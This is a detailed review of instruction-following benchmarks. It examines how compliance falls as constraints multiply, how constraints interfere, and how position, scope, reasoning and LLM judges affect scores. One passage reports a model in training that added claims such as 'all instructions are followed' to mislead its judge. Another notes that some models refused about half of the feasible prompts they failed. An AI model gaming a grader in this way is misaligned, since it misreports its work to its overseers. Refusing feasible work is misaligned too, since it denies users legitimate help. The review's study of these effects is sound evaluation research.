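The published scores give more reason for concern about Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. It scored itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and each of the two Gemini models about 5 points higher. It had also written the tasks and their checklists. However, both of the other judges also ranked it first, so its first place did not depend on its own verdicts.

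### Comparing models and diagnosing answers

A developer choosing between two models can use checklist scores if the same judge marks both and the gap is large. Small gaps are less reliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, as a judge, scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other two judges scored Gemini higher.

Scores from different judges are not comparable. Every judge rated Opus higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet's score with Opus as the judge (76.8%) was higher than Opus's score with GPT-5.5 as the judge (73.3%).

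Even when a single judge scores every model, comparing the scores assumes that the judge is equally strict with each one. That assumption may not hold for a model trained to score well with a judge. During training, He and colleagues' model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving higher scores.

Comparing categories is riskier than comparing models. If a judge is lenient about tone, tone will look easy for every model, and a developer may wrongly conclude that it needs no work. In MOSAIC, GPT-4o mini passed at least 92% of every model's answers on six of the eight constraints it judged. The models may have been good at all six, or the judge may have overlooked failures. Human labels for each constraint would help distinguish these explanations.

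The verdict on a single answer is the least reliable result. Tasks in *ComplexIF* average 5.4 judged items, and even the two judges that agreed most differed on 5.5% of items. If those disagreements were spread at random, the two judges would differ on at least one item in about a quarter of answers. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a single "no" fails an answer, so a judge's mistake could send a developer looking for a fault that isn't there.

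Using several judges can reduce how much people have to check. All three judges in *ComplexIF* gave the same verdict on 90.2% of the judged items, so a person could start by checking the remaining 9.8%. All three judges could miss the same failure, so the person would also need to check a sample of the items on which the judges agreed.

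## Experiments on the number of constraints

Models usually have lower prompt-level pass rates on prompts with more constraints. Each constraint adds a chance to fail, but a model may also follow every constraint less reliably when there are many, or particular constraints may interfere with each other. Researchers try to separate these causes by varying the number of constraints and comparing the results with a simple calculation.

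### The product rule

Suppose that constraints fail independently, meaning that breaking one makes a model neither more nor less likely to break another. The chance of meeting all *k* constraints is then the product of their pass rates:

P(all k) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If every constraint has the same pass rate *p*, the product is pᵏ.

| Pass rate of each constraint | One constraint | Five constraints | Ten constraints |
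|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model that follows each constraint 90% of the time would meet every constraint in a ten-constraint prompt only about a third of the time, even though no single constraint is harder to follow than before.

Real failures may be linked. The model with the 90% constraint-level pass rate could fail all ten constraints in 10% of answers and meet all ten in the rest, or it could fail exactly one constraint in every answer and never meet all ten. A prompt-level pass rate above the product therefore means that failures cluster in certain answers, and a rate below it means that they are spread across more answers than chance would predict.

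### Adding constraints to the same task

In IFEval, prompts with different numbers of constraints also have different core tasks, so either could affect the score. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) keeps the task the same while varying the number of constraints. It attaches between one and ten compatible constraints to each of 216 tasks from IFEval, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and up to six coding style rules to each of 500 programming problems. Programs check all the constraints.

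The researchers then used the product rule to predict the prompt-level pass rate in two ways. The first multiplied the pass rates measured when each constraint was the only one in the prompt. The second used the pass rates measured when each constraint appeared with others. The table shows the average error in percentage points across six models.

| Pass rates in the product | 5 writing constraints | 10 writing constraints | 3 style rules | 6 style rules |
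|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Measured with the other constraints | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Multiplying the pass rates of constraints tested alone poorly predicted how often models would follow a whole list, because models followed each constraint less reliably in longer lists. Multiplying the lower pass rates measured in those lists came close to the actual results, so failures on different constraints were roughly independent in these tests.

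Most of the loss can come from one constraint. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%. The researchers do not identify the cause, but one of the other rules required a standard licence notice, which could have contained a line over the limit. A developer who tested only the line limit would have missed the problem. The programs still passed their functional tests about as often as before.

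Harada and colleagues also tried to predict pass rates for longer lists from the number of constraints alone. A statistical model fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints predicted the pass rate for ten to within 3 points on average. When they fitted it to prompts with at most five, the error was 15 points.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva tested newer models with more types of constraint. Constraint Saturation Evaluation has 4,527 prompts with 1 to 12 constraints each, drawn from 36 types. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight characters, and three required words. Fifteen models answered the prompts, and programs made 369,753 checks on their responses. Some prompts were deliberately impossible to satisfy, so the results below come from the 314,108 checks on the other prompts.

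The program that built the prompts shuffled the order of the constraints and drew their values from the same ranges for every list length. It also rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy, including about 98% of random combinations at 12 constraints, so the longest lists come from a narrower selection.

The average constraint-level pass rate followed a simple curve:

pass rate at k constraints = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

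Each additional constraint reduced the average pass rate to 92.2% of its previous value, and the prompt-level rate fell much faster. Vasileva fitted the curve for the average pass rate to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

| Constraints | Average share of constraints met | Prompts with every constraint met |
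|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

The curve averages 15 models whose results varied widely. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. GPT-5.5's prompt-level rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

Some of the decline comes from the test conditions. Most models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, and some used much of that for reasoning. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a higher limit, its prompt-level rate dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the possible prompts they failed. A checker counts a refusal or a cut-off answer as several broken constraints, although the model may have been able to follow each of them.

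### Which constraints declined fastest

Pass rates for structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, fell about twice as fast as those for lexical constraints. Relative to the pass rate in prompts with one constraint, each added constraint lowered the rate by about 7.3 points for structural constraints and about 3.6 for lexical ones. In prompts with at least eight constraints, models still avoided a forbidden word 87% of the time but produced an exact number of characters only 4.5% of the time.

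The order of the groups depends partly on which constraint types the benchmark includes. In an earlier version with 30 types and 14 models, Vasileva found that performance declined fastest on relational constraints, at 2.4 times the rate for lexical ones. The ranking may therefore not hold for a different set of constraints.

Vasileva also gave each answer a score for partial compliance. If the prompt asks for 50 words, an answer with 48 fails the constraint but scores about 0.96. She calls the difference between the average partial score and the pass rate the comprehension-maintenance gap. The gap was 50 points for a ban on repeating any word (an average partial score of 78.6% and a pass rate of 28.4%) and 2 points for including required words. Pass rates tended to decline faster for constraints with larger gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope of the pass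 rate.

Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but could not maintain it throughout the answer. This would be useful for diagnosis, but a high partial score is weak evidence of understanding, because an ordinary paragraph contains many words that occur only once, whether or not the writer is trying to avoid repetition. The ban on a particular letter also had a large gap, of 49 points, but its pass rate hardly fell as lists grew longer. In failed answers where the model tried to avoid the letter, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text. If the model had followed the rule at first and gradually lost track of it, the violations should have come later.

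### Checking whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that constraints fail nearly independently and that the prompt-level rate falls sharply because small risks multiply. The averages seem to contradict this. If each of eight constraints independently had a 40.7% chance of being met, models would have met all eight in about 0.08% of answers (0.407⁸). The observed rate was 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

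Much of this gap comes from averaging the rates of unequal models before multiplying. Suppose one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%. Their average is 50%, which predicts a 25% chance of meeting two constraints. But the models' separate chances are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The same correction to Vasileva's data, raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging, gives 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that figure.

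Averages over unequal types are misleading too. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, it should meet both 9% of the time if the two are independent, but squaring the average rate of 50% again gives 25%. A proper test would multiply each model's own pass rates for the exact types in each prompt, measured in lists of the same length. Vasileva's published comparison does not do this. In it, models beat the independent prediction by 26 points even on prompts with a single constraint, where no other constraint could affect the result. The baseline evidently uses pass rates that are too low for short lists.

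The published figures allow a rough check of independence within individual models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints in prompts with six, so it would have met all six in 40% of those prompts if failures were independent. It did so in at least 50%. Claude 4.7 Opus also met every constraint in at least 50% of prompts with five, compared with the 33% predicted from its average pass rate. These results suggest that failures cluster more than they would if they were independent, although the check averages over constraint types, so some prompts may have had easier combinations.

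Refusals and cut-off answers would cause such clustering because they break many constraints at once. Some prompts also seem to be persistently hard for a particular model. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, their success improved only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because they kept failing the same prompts.

Her main evidence for independence is a correlation coefficient for each pair of constraints, A and B:

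φ = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] ÷ √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

Here P(A) is the share of answers that meet A. The coefficient is 1 if the model always meets both constraints or breaks both, and 0 if the two results are unrelated. Vasileva calculated it for each model and took the median for each pair. These medians averaged +0.067 over 601 pairs, which is a weak correlation. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, so weak correlations can have a larger combined effect. If every pair had this correlation, a standard statistical model of correlated outcomes would raise GPT-5.5's predicted rate for eight constraints from 17% to about 24%.

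The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, the correlation between a required sum of numbers and a required count of different numbers was 0.49. When Vasileva regrouped the constraints by such features, the average size of the correlation was 0.113 within groups and 0.058 between them. Shared features therefore predict joint failures better than her original dimensions, for which the difference was not significant.

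### Constraints spread over a conversation

The experiments above put all the constraints in one message. *ComplexIF* tests whether models can also combine constraints from different turns of a conversation. Its program-checked half was built in four steps:

1. A language model removes the output requirements from a request in an existing benchmark, which leaves only the topic.
2. Another model plans 4 to 10 user messages about that topic and works one to three constraints from IFBench into them. The opening message always contains the first constraint.
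3. A strong model writes the assistant's earlier replies, which are the same for every model tested.
4. The strong model makes up to eight attempts at the final answer. The task stays in the benchmark only if at least one attempt meets every constraint.

The resulting 1,245 tasks are possible but hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every constraint in 48.4% of them.

| Constraints | Average share of constraints met | All met, average of 14 models | All met, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All met, Claude Opus 4.6 |
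|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 15.3% |

*ComplexIF* found that, unlike in the two previous experiments, models met a similar share of constraints regardless of how many the prompt contained. It therefore attributes the falling prompt-level rate to the difficulty of meeting several constraints jointly rather than to each one becoming harder.

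The filter in step 4 may have contributed to this result. It keeps a task with three constraints only if the strong model can meet all three together, so very hard constraints are more likely to remain in tasks where they appear alone. All 14 models met a larger share of constraints in tasks with two constraints than in tasks with one. An extra constraint is unlikely to make the others easier, so the mix of constraints probably differed. That difference could hide a real drop in performance caused by adding constraints.

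*ComplexIF* also tests whether each model meets the constraints in a task independently of one another. If so, a model that meets a share *q* of constraints should meet all *k* in about qᵏ of the tasks. Every model did better than this, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, met 42.3% of the constraints in tasks with three, so it would be expected to meet all three in 7.6% of those tasks, but it did so in 15.3%. This is probably because some tasks make all of their constraints hard to meet. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, 36% were not solved by any model.

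In *ComplexIF*, conversation length made no detectable difference to accuracy between 4 and 10 turns, and models met constraints from the opening message about as often as later ones. However, a strong model wrote the earlier replies, which could serve as correct examples, so the test may understate how often models stop following a constraint when the earlier replies are their own. In *SEQUOR*, accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations.

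The second half of *ComplexIF* contains judged constraints, such as tone or audience. Models met 90.6% of the individual items on average, but their prompt-level rate fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three items to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20. The 14 models' rankings on the two halves had a correlation of 0.92. As with the rankings on WildIFEval, this agreement is weak evidence of a common ability, because stronger models tend to do better on both halves. Differences between the two rankings are more informative about particular models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third on judged constraints but sixth on program-checked ones.

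### Impossible combinations

Anand and Chattaraj tested seven list lengths, from 1 to 20 instructions. For each length, they drew 30 random lists from their 22 program-checked instructions and applied each list to ten questions. They did not screen the lists for conflicts, because real prompts can contain instructions that clash. The table shows the share of instructions that three models followed when giving advice.

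| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 16 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

The researchers then tested all 231 possible pairs of the 22 instructions. For each pair, they compared how often a model followed both with the product of its pass rates on each instruction alone:

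interaction = P(A and B together) − P(A alone) × P(B alone)

A negative value means that the instructions work less well together than separately. The researchers found that 15 pairs were logically impossible. Nine required an answer in JSON and something JSON does not allow, such as a Markdown heading. Another required at most 50 words and at least 150. A model cannot satisfy such pairs, so failing one is not evidence of weakness.

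These pairs also limit the scores in the table. Any list of more than 18 of the instructions includes at least one of the 15 impossible pairs. In every list of 20, at least two instructions have to fail, and in most lists four do, so a perfect model would score between 80% and 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's decline to 60.4% is due partly to the model's errors and partly to these conflicts in the prompts.

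Of the other 216 pairs, which were possible, 26 (12%) did significantly worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than the product predicted. The exact share is doubtful because the paper's confidence interval for it, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not include the estimate. Some conflicts were very strong. For example, Claude always complied when asked only for exactly five bullet points or only for a section of at least two assumptions, but it never did both when given the two instructions together.

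That failure may come from how the checker applies the rule. A model might write five bullet points of advice and then list its assumptions in more bullets. A reader could accept the answer, but a program that counts bullets in the whole text would reject it. Separating impossible pairs of instructions from possible ones prevents some failures from being wrongly blamed on the model, but a developer still has to read the failed answers to find out whether the model or the checker misapplied an instruction.

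Conflicts between pairs of instructions do not explain why some models do worse than others. GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts (36 including impossible pairs, compared with 41 for Claude and 48 for Gemini), yet its score fell the most. Its weakness also depended on the task. With 20 instructions on programming problems, it followed 44.3% of them and Claude followed 44.7%.

Anand and Chattaraj tried to recover some of the loss by having Claude reorganise each list, merge overlapping instructions and state which should take priority in a conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points on average for lists of 8 to 20 instructions, and Gemini's by 3 points, but did not clearly change Claude's. Making the prompt longer or only reordering it had almost no effect on GPT-5-mini. The reorganised list still contained the same requirements, so some of GPT-5-mini's failures came from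 how the instructions were presented.

Vasileva used 444 impossible prompts to see which constraint models would give up. When a prompt banned a letter but required a word that contained it, models always broke the ban, but included the required word only 73% of the time. When a prompt banned digits but also required numbers written as digits, models obeyed the ban 91% of the time. Neither a simple preference for requirements nor one for prohibitions explains both results.

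### Hundreds of keywords

An earlier paper, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), introduced IFScale, a test with far longer lists. The model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models tested in 2025 included 68% of them.

In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, repeated this test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models included every word from lists of 500, so Arize lengthened the lists. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

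These results are compatible with Constraint Saturation Evaluation, where GPT-5.5 met only 80.2% of the constraints in lists of eight, because the two tests use different types of constraints. IFScale repeats one easy type, which a model can satisfy by adding a word without undoing the others. Required words were also among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's mixed lists. A model can miss an exact word count whenever it changes a sentence to meet another constraint. The number of constraints is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless their types are known.

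The IFScale figures are also constraint-level rates. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50, so it would fail under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Whether constraints interfere

Vasileva argues that failures accumulate without particular constraints interfering with each other, while Anand and Chattaraj found dozens of conflicting pairs. They disagree partly because they chose different prompts. Vasileva's program removed contradictory combinations before testing, and *ComplexIF* kept only tasks that a strong model had solved. Anand and Chattaraj kept contradictory combinations and also used several instructions about the layout of the whole answer, which conflict with each other more directly than keyword instructions do.

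The statistics also measure different effects. Suppose a model follows constraints A and B 90% of the time when each appears alone. When they appear together, it still follows A 90% of the time but follows B only 50% of the time, whether or not it follows A. It then follows both in 45% of answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and Chattaraj's interaction | 0.45 − 0.90 × 0.90 | −0.36, a strong conflict |
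| Vasileva's φ, before dividing | 0.45 − 0.90 × 0.50 | 0, no correlation |

Vasileva's coefficient compares the pass rate for the pair with each constraint's pass rate in prompts that already contain both, so it does not reflect the fall from 90% to 50%. Her low correlations therefore do not show that constraints have no effect on each other, or support her conclusion that choosing different combinations would not help. The falling pass rates for individual constraints in her data, and the line limit in Harada and colleagues' experiment, show that a constraint can become much harder to follow when others are present.

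A developer can test whether a failure comes from a conflict between constraints or from their number. If a model writes a 140-word summary despite a 100-word limit, the developer can first run the prompt with the word limit as its only constraint. If the model still exceeds the limit, the other constraints are not needed to explain the failure. If it complies, the developer can add the other constraints back one at a time, running each version repeatedly. A sudden fall in compliance after one addition suggests a conflict with that constraint, while a gradual fall suggests that the number of constraints is the problem.

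## Experiments on the type, position and scope of constraints

How hard it is to follow ten constraints at once depends on which ones they are, their order and how much of the answer each one covers. Purpura and colleagues designed MOSAIC to separate the effects of type, position and number. They combined four writing tasks, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with eight products, such as a savings account or a fitness monitor, and attached 1 to 20 constraints from their pool of 21. They sampled 4,000 of the resulting 765,472 prompts so that every list length was equally common and each constraint appeared about equally often at each length. They could only roughly balance the constraints' positions because they had to keep or drop whole prompts. Seven models answered the prompts in November 2025.

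### A failure hidden in a category average

Llama 3.3 70B met 94% of MOSAIC's formatting constraints and DeepSeek-R1 8B met 77%. The rates for the six individual constraints do not support the conclusion a developer might draw from these averages alone, that DeepSeek is somewhat worse at formatting in general.

| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
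| Answer in JSON | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Special marker at the start | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Special marker at the end | 98% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Paragraphs of 2 to 4 sentences | 88% | 87% | 62% | 64% |
| Body of 2 or 3 paragraphs | 81% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Body organised into lists with dashes | 99% | 7% | 34% | 42% |
| Formatting average | 94% | 77% | 82% | 84% |

Without the list constraint, the averages would be 93% for Llama and 91% for DeepSeek. Almost the whole gap comes from one constraint.

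The checker may be part of the reason. It passes an answer if at least half of the lines begin with a dash. The instruction concerns only the body, but the checker's published definition covers every line. An email with a subject line, a greeting, two headings, a closing line and a name would therefore fail with five list items, because 5 of its 11 lines begin with a dash, but pass with seven, because 7 of 13 do. A list with asterisks would score zero. It does break the instruction, but this is a different fault from writing no list at all. When Vasileva audited the checkers in an earlier version of her benchmark, she found 101 cases of asterisks where the prompt had asked for dashes.

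The list constraint may also conflict with the JSON constraint. Valid JSON strings use escape codes for line breaks, so a checker that reads line by line would find no line beginning with a dash unless it parsed the JSON first. Because the list lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 20, about 63% of the prompts that ask for lists should also ask for JSON. If all of those failed and all the others passed, the pass rate would be 37%, close to Qwen3's 34%.

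This conflict cannot explain most of DeepSeek's failures. Even if all its passes came from prompts without JSON, it would have passed fewer than one in five of those prompts. The two constraints are also compatible in practice, since Llama passed both checks almost every time. Llama may have done this by putting real line breaks inside the JSON, because the JSON checker gives partial credit for answers with small syntax errors.

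DeepSeek is probably able to write a list, since it produced JSON and the start marker in more than 90% of cases. The high rate for the start marker also makes it unlikely that the checker read DeepSeek's written reasoning along with its answer. About ten of the 4,000 prompts should contain the list constraint alone, and checking DeepSeek's answers to those would be a quick test. If they pass, another constraint is responsible for the failures. If they fail, a developer can see whether the model wrote prose, used a different bullet or wrote too few items for the checker.

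### Constraints that work against each other

Purpura and colleagues also calculated correlations between scores on pairs of constraints. A negative correlation means that answers scoring higher on one constraint tend to score lower on the other. The table shows four pairs, with a dash where the researchers did not list a correlation. They listed only those that were statistically significant and larger than 0.2 in either direction.

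| Pair | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease and required keywords | −0.28 | −0.34 | – |
| JSON and start marker | – | −0.53 | +0.63 |
| Required and forbidden keywords | −0.44 | – | – |
| Short paragraphs and short body | +0.45 | +0.78 | +0.40 |

Required keywords conflict with reading ease because the reading-ease formula subtracts 84.6 points for each additional syllable per word. For example, the savings account keyword "flexibility" has five syllables. Using it in place of a one-syllable word in a 100-word text adds four syllables and lowers the score by 84.6 × 4 ÷ 100, or 3.4 points. Three such uses lower it by about 10 points, the width of the target range of 70 to 80. A model can still meet both constraints by writing shorter sentences. The correlation was between −0.28 and −0.34 for all five open-weight models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and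 Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no correlation above the threshold.

The correlation between JSON and the start marker is harder to interpret. Purpura and colleagues suggest that writing JSON disrupts Qwen3's use of the marker, which is plausible because JSON has to begin with a bracket. But Qwen3 never missed the marker in the published pass rates, and a result that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The correlations were therefore probably calculated from the checkers' graded scores, before the researchers converted them to pass or fail. A user would not notice this conflict, since Qwen3 passed both checks almost every time. Claude did too, yet its correlation was strongly positive.

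Required and forbidden keywords belong to the same category, but Llama's scores on them moved in opposite directions. Both come from the same five keywords for each product, and a text about a savings account that must mention "security" may easily mention "growth" too. Scores for short paragraphs and a short body rise and fall together because both constraints depend on where the model puts its paragraph breaks. As in Vasileva's results on joint failures, the features of the text that the constraints depend on explain these patterns better than the constraints' categories do.

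### Position in the list

Purpura and colleagues found that moving the most important constraint to the top of a long list would help only some models. The Llama models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed early constraints more reliably (a primacy effect), while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude followed later ones more reliably (a recency effect). For Claude and Gemini, compliance rose sharply at position 19 and dropped at position 20.

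Some of the primacy effect may come from how the researchers calculated it. The rate for position 1 includes prompts of every length, but the rate for position 20 includes only prompts with 20 constraints. Nearly all the models did worse on prompts with more than 15 constraints, so late positions would look worse even if position had no effect. The same bias would hide a recency effect, which makes the results for Mixtral, Gemini and Claude more convincing. The drop at position 20 is less certain, because only about 200 prompts are that long, which gives a compliance rate near 90% a margin of error of about four percentage points.

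Vasileva avoided this bias in Constraint Saturation Evaluation by comparing positions only within lists of the same length. The correlation between position and pass rate had an average absolute value of 0.029 across lengths from 2 to 12, and its sign varied. Even the largest correlation, −0.073 for lists of five, accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in results.

The two findings may be compatible. Vasileva's figures pool 15 models, so primacy in some and recency in others would cancel out. Her measure would also not detect a pattern in which models follow the first and last constraints more often than those in the middle. She cites an earlier study, *Order Matters*, in which changing the order affected performance by up to 25%. A developer who uses one model can test it for order effects by shuffling the constraints in a prompt several times and comparing the results.

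### One section or the whole document

A constraint's scope is the part of the answer it applies to. Goldstein and colleagues tested constraints on individual sections and on whole documents in LIFT-Bench, which has 784 tasks that ask for a document on a topic from Wikipedia. In the sectioned tasks, the prompt gives an outline and attaches constraints to particular sections. For example, one section on the Ice Hockey World Championships has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In the whole-document tasks, there is no outline, and every constraint applies to the full text. The researchers ran each task eight times on 17 models.

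| Model | Sectioned tasks | Whole-document tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The scores are averages over constraints, so they resemble a constraint-level pass rate. GPT-5.5 led on the sectioned tasks, but five models beat it on the whole-document tasks. GPT-5 nano scored higher on whole-document tasks than on sectioned ones, probably because whole-document tasks have far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 scored significantly lower on whole documents.

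The number of constraints therefore does not explain the drop, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

| | Sectioned tasks | Whole-document tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Given in the prompt | None |
| Presentation of constraints | Bulleted list for each section | Running prose |
| Number of constraints | Up to 80 across the document | 2 to 10 |
| Text shown to the judge | The relevant section, table or list | The whole answer |
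| Score | 10% for following the outline | Constraints only |

The points for the outline make little difference. If GPT-5.5 earned all of them, it still scored about 0.96 on the remaining constraints. The judge model probably does not explain the drop either. In the researchers' tests, the judge accepted nearly everything when given a whole document, which would raise the whole-document scores.

The presentation of the constraints could matter more, because a model may overlook a requirement in running prose that it would notice in a list. Goldstein and colleagues also built a bulleted format for whole-document tasks but did not use it in the released benchmark. Conflicts could also matter, because the program that generates the tasks does not check for contradictions between different types of constraint, and in a whole-document task they all apply to the same text. For instance, a rule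 that everything must be in capitals would also cover Python code requested in the same prompt, which would rarely work in capitals. To isolate the effect of scope, researchers would have to keep the constraints and their presentation the same and change only the part of the document the constraints apply to.

Constraints on other sections of a document had little effect on the strongest models' scores for a given section. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections with the same number of constraints while the rest of the document became more heavily constrained. Each of three increases lowered the section's score by an average of 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

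The average scores again hide differences between constraint types. Frontier models scored near the maximum on following the outline, counting emojis and covering the required content. They differed most on lists, tables, code and letter case. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same average on sectioned tasks, but Kimi K3 did much better on code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost points mainly on lists and tables. A company that wants reports with many tables would learn little from the overall score.

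### Reasoning before the answer

Some models let the user switch off their written reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses this switch to test the same models on IFEval with and without reasoning. It covers five sizes of Qwen3 and, as a check, four Hunyuan models from Tencent. The scoring program received only the final text. The table shows the prompt-level pass rates for five of the nine models and the share of prompts whose result changed.

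| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

The overall changes are small because gains and losses nearly cancel out. With reasoning, Qwen3 14B lost only half a percentage point, but its result changed on one prompt in ten. Any small alteration to the prompt might have caused some of these changes, and the study has no comparison that would show how many.

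The changes follow a pattern by type, however. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups:

- **Planning (5 types):** the model has to count, coordinate parts of the answer or keep track of a property of the whole text. Reasoning raised Qwen3's pass rate by 5.3 points.
- **Precision (9 types):** success depends on an exact local form, so one stray word or punctuation mark can cause a failure. Reasoning lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points.
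- **Neutral (11 types):** reasoning had no consistent effect.

Qwen3's losses on precision partly reflect how Senthil Kumar defined that group, which consists of the constraint types on which reasoning consistently hurt Qwen3. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. With reasoning, all four improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and declined by 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision. They answered the same 541 prompts as Qwen3, so the pattern still needs testing on other prompts.

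Much of the loss on precision is related to length. Reasoning made the final answers longer on average, which gives a model more chances to make a small mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 20%, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8, while the gain on planning was still 3.6 points. This comparison kept 43% of the pairs and excluded those whose length reasoning had changed most.

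Senthil Kumar also measured how relevant the written reasoning was to each constraint, using a small model trained to match search queries with text. For planning constraints, this relevance had almost no correlation with success (0.02). It was highest on average when the evaluated model passed without reasoning but failed with it. The model is therefore unlikely to have failed because it ignored the constraint, although it could still have misinterpreted it.

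*ComplexIF* reports much larger benefits from reasoning. On its program-checked tasks, reasoning raised the prompt-level pass rate of Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0% and that of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B, which always reasons, improved from 12.7% at its lowest setting to 23.1% at its highest. By comparison, moving from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 without reasoning added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

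Vasileva, on the other hand, found no benefit from planning. She told three models to write a plan before answering and compared the results with those from a prompt of the same length without that instruction. The curves she fitted to the constraint-level pass rates were:

without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1)

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1)

At eight constraints, both curves are at 64%. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always wrote the plan, so they did not ignore the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote it 56% of the time.

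Vasileva's result does not contradict the other two studies, because she did not compare reasoning with no reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro already reasoned at length in her tests, so an extra plan may add little. Some models benefited more when she asked them to check and revise their finished answers. This raised the share of prompts with every constraint met by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude.

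The difference between IFEval and *ComplexIF* may come from their constraints. *ComplexIF* uses constraints from IFBench, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. A model can draft the sentence in its reasoning, count the words and correct the draft. Many IFEval constraints don't need this, so reasoning helps less and the longer answers can do harm. This would fit the gains on planning constraints in Senthil Kumar's study. But Qwen3.5 is newer than Qwen3, and its training may have taught it to use reasoning better. Running Qwen3.5 27B on IFEval in both modes would help separate these explanations.

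For now, a developer cannot assume that reasoning will help with every constraint. It is safer to run the actual prompts with and without reasoning and compare results for each constraint type, since the average can stay the same while performance on individual constraints improves or gets worse.

### One ability or several

If each category corresponded to a separate ability, models that were good at one length constraint should tend to be good at other length constraints, even after accounting for their general capability. This can be tested with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain why models that pass certain test items also tend to pass certain others.

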